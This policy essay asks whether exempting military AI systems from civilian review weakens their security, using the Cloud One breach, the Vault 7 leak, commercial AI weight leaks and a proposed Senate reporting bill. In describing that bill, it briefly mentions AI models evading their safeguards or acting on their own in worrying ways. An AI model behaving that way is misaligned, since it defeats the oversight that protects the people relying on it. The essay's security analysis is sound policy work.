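Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, runs scores of applications, including programs for pay, maintenance, radar data and tracking bombs and missiles. It uses servers from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. In November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had broken into it (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). According to the report, staff had discovered the intrusion during an upgrade within the previous month or so. One source said the hackers had reached the control plane, which administrators use to manage the rest of the platform. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had taken any data.

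The next day, the Associated Press quoted another anonymous source as calling the breach a minor nuisance that had not affected any classified or mission-critical system. In ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), the same source dated the break-in to early 2026. If both reports are right, the hackers may have had access for more than six months before anyone noticed. The two accounts of the damage are harder to reconcile, and the Air Force has declined to comment on either. The milder account is possible, because intruders can control a platform without touching every program on it. Whatever the damage, the response caused trouble, because administrators blocked updates to applications already running on Cloud One just as technology companies disclosed a batch of serious software flaws.

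DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) quotes Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until 2021, as saying the service should detect such intruders "in minutes, let alone days". Chaillan had wanted continuous monitoring and more use of AI. His criticism is informed, but he also founded a company that sells AI to the government. Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said it was unclear how the Pentagon vets its suppliers.

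No public evidence links the Cloud One breach to an AI exemption or shows that the hackers accessed an AI model. The breach does show that a military customer can run important systems on an outside company's servers and take months to find an intruder. In 2023 the platform's managers had claimed a "100% success rate" in repelling attacks, but they could only have counted the attacks they knew about.

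### Vault 7

The strongest evidence that poor security at an exempt organisation led to a leak comes from the CIA. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. A CIA task force finished its report on the leak that October. Parts of the report became public through the trial of Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version in June 2020.

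The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence built the tools. The task force wrote that the center's everyday security practices had become "woefully lax". Staff shared administrators' passwords. The center had no effective controls on copying files to removable drives, and old material stayed available to users indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, so someone with access to one could often reach many others. The center had also made no plan for limiting the damage if its tools became public.

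The task force estimated that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The range is so wide because the network kept too few records for investigators to tell what had left. Nobody was monitoring the network's users either. The theft took place in spring 2016, and the CIA learned of it about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force said that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known.

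Schulte's first trial, in 2020, ended without a verdict on the main charges. His lawyers had argued that the network was so open that other people could have taken the files. A second jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, a term that also covered unrelated crimes.

Wyden published the report with a letter to John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence. In 2014, Congress had let the Department of Homeland Security issue binding cybersecurity directives to federal agencies but exempted the intelligence agencies, expecting them to do better than the minimum. Wyden called the exemption a mistake. He wrote that the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office and Ratcliffe's own office had not turned on a standard protection against forged emails, which the department had ordered civilian agencies to adopt in 2017. The intelligence agencies also had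 not protected their internet domain names with a second login step.

Wyden's letter is good evidence that exempt agencies fell behind on basic precautions, but the directives it cites would not have stopped the Vault 7 theft. They cover email and websites, but the employee copied files from an internal network with no internet connection.

The CIA was also already subject to a much more relevant rule. In 2011, after Chelsea Manning gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks, President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes against insider threats. Standards issued the next year required agencies to monitor users on classified networks. Five years after the order, the CIA was still not monitoring users on the network that held its hacking tools. The problem was that nobody with enough authority had checked whether the agency followed the rule.

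In January 2022 President Biden signed a memorandum that narrowed the gap Wyden had complained about. It required national security systems to match or exceed the civilian federal standards and let the NSA issue binding directives for those systems. The intelligence agencies therefore gained a reviewer with real power, though the NSA is itself an intelligence agency.

Vault 7 supports the largely uncontroversial link between weak security and leaks. How much weak security matters depends on the thief. Shared passwords help a junior employee steal files they are not supposed to see, but Peter Williams ran Trenchant and had legitimate access to its exploits, so better passwords would have made little difference. A security reviewer might have caught him by requiring someone else to approve each copy.

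### Stricter buildings, and leaks from reviewed organisations

A version of a model that runs only on a classified network is exempt from civilian review but probably better guarded than the public version. Classified facilities often have stricter security than the offices of a commercial AI company, where engineers may handle the model's weights on machines with internet access. To steal the weights from a classified network, a thief would need a clearance and a way to carry the file out.

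Secure buildings do not stop leaks by people who are trusted to work in them. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified military documents in a chat group for video game fans. His superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job more than once, and had not fully reported it. But he took text and photographs of documents, and a 500-gigabyte model would have been much harder to remove.

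Companies with no military exemption have also had leaks. Meta and Mistral lost control of model weights through people they had trusted with copies. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read discussions about the design of its technology, but did not get into the systems where the company builds its models. These leaks show that civilian companies can be careless, but not that civilian review fails, because they happened before the AI Act's duties applied and nobody had reviewed the companies' security under that law.

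Microsoft is a better test, because outside assessors had approved the security of its cloud for government use. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a Microsoft signing key to read the email of about 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

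Civilian agencies that must follow the Homeland Security directives also lose data. The Straits Times's list of incidents before the Cloud One report includes a hack at the Treasury and a leak of personnel information from Homeland Security, which issues the directives. Outside rules evidently do not guarantee good security, but they might still reduce the number of breaches, an effect that a list of failures cannot measure.

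### Secrecy and more determined attackers

The public record of leaks is a poor guide to which kind of organisation is more secure, and it probably makes exempt systems look safer than they are. Military and intelligence agencies rarely announce their leaks and breaches. The public learned of Vault 7 from WikiLeaks and of the Cloud One breach from anonymous sources. Civilian companies don't always announce breaches either. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion but not the public, who learned of it from The New York Times more than a year later. But laws require companies to announce many thefts of customers' data, and shareholders can sue over concealed breaches.

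Military systems also attract more and better attackers, which makes exempt systems look less secure than they are. A foreign intelligence service will spend years trying to get into a targeting model, but not a hiring tool. Even if both had the same defences, the targeting model would leak more often.

Suppose a commercial company faces ten serious theft attempts a year and stops 99 per cent of them. On average, it will suffer one loss every ten years. A military contractor that faces 100 attempts a year and stops 99.5 per cent will suffer one every two years. If all of the company's losses become public but only one in five of the contractor's do, newspapers will report an average of one loss per decade from each. A reader would conclude that the two were equally secure, although the contractor stops a larger share of attempts and suffers five times as many losses.

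The famous cases are a skewed sample for another reason. Even among losses that become public, reporters and researchers will write far more about military ones, such as a stolen spying tool, than about civilian ones, such as a stolen parking program.

Some agencies may also seek exemptions from review and neglect security because they are in a hurry. The CIA task force wrote that the center had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems because of pressure to meet urgent needs. Such an agency's exempt systems would leak more than others even if the exemptions had no effect, and ending the exemptions would not make the agency more careful.

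### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

When a defence exemption removes outside review, a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026 would give the reviewer's job to the customer, the Pentagon. According to Vincent, the defence secretary would have to issue reporting rules for companies with large Pentagon AI contracts within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

The companies would have to describe their security measures and who can reach the weights and the training process. They would also have to disclose past thefts, sabotage and cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted on its own in worrying ways. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would report an incident such as the theft of weights within 72 hours of discovery, and a flaw in a model within seven days of finding that it was serious.

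The bill covers model weights, which the existing contractor rules mostly miss. Companies would also have to answer questions about their security in general, including the security of servers that hold the original of a commercial model. Exemption from civilian AI law would not remove this duty, because it would depend on the contract's size.

The bill shares a weakness with self-assessment, because the Pentagon would receive the company's own description of its defences. The security guidance the bill calls for would also be voluntary. MORSECORP's self-assessed score of 104 would have passed a certification every 90 days until somebody tested it. The 72-hour reporting deadline would start only when the company discovered the theft. Under the same rule, the CIA would have had nothing to report for about a year after the 2016 theft of its files, by which time WikiLeaks had made the theft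 public.

Regular certification might still have an effect that a single declaration lacks. Knowingly giving the government false information is a crime, so an executive who has to sign every three months has a personal reason to ask the engineers whether the answers are true. The information would also let officials compare suppliers. If one company let 40 people access its model weights and another let 2,000, the Pentagon could ask the second one why.

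Despite its title, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would probably not have covered Trenchant, whose exploits were not AI. Even at an AI company, management would make the reports, and in Williams's case the thief was a manager. A separate channel for staff to report to the Pentagon would help with that. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the senators may have to reintroduce it.

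### A comparison that would settle the question

Counting leaks will not show whether exemption weakens security, even if agencies disclosed all of them, because thefts of AI systems seem to be too rare. If 4 per cent of exempt systems and 2 per cent of reviewed ones leaked each year, researchers would need about 1,140 years of observation for each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard. With twelve systems of each kind, that would take 95 years.

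Staged thefts would answer the question much faster. The Pentagon could place a worthless file that looks like a model's weights on a number of contractors' systems, hire testers to try to steal it, and record whether they got it out and how long the contractor took to notice. If testers succeeded against 80 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, about 40 systems in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The greater appeal of military targets would not affect the result, because the same testers would try equally hard everywhere. The testers would know about every failure, even on secret systems, and officials could publish totals without naming any system.

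A lottery should assign contractors to three groups. The first would go through only the existing military checks, the second would also complete a civilian safety review of the kind the AI Act requires, and the third would have an outside security assessment instead of the civilian review. If companies chose for themselves, the careful ones would volunteer for review and do better whether or not it helped. Comparing certified contractors with uncertified ones would mislead for the same reason. The testers would come back after a year, when everyone had had time to fix what the reviewers found.

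If civilian review made AI systems harder to steal than military checks alone did, the critics of exemption would be right. If only the security assessment helped, exemption from AI law would matter little for security, and governments that wanted fewer leaks should pay for assessors instead. The Pentagon now has a good opportunity to test the security assessment, because it has suspended compulsory certification. If it brings certification back, assessors could not visit every contractor at once, so it could choose the order at random for almost nothing and compare contractors already assessed with those still waiting.

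Ordinary contractors are easier to recruit for such an experiment than the few companies that train the largest models, but a result from a drone-parts supplier may not apply to OpenAI. Staged thefts mostly measure defences against outsiders, though a contractor's owners could let a tester pose as a new employee. None of the tests would show how a manager like Williams behaves when offered millions of dollars.
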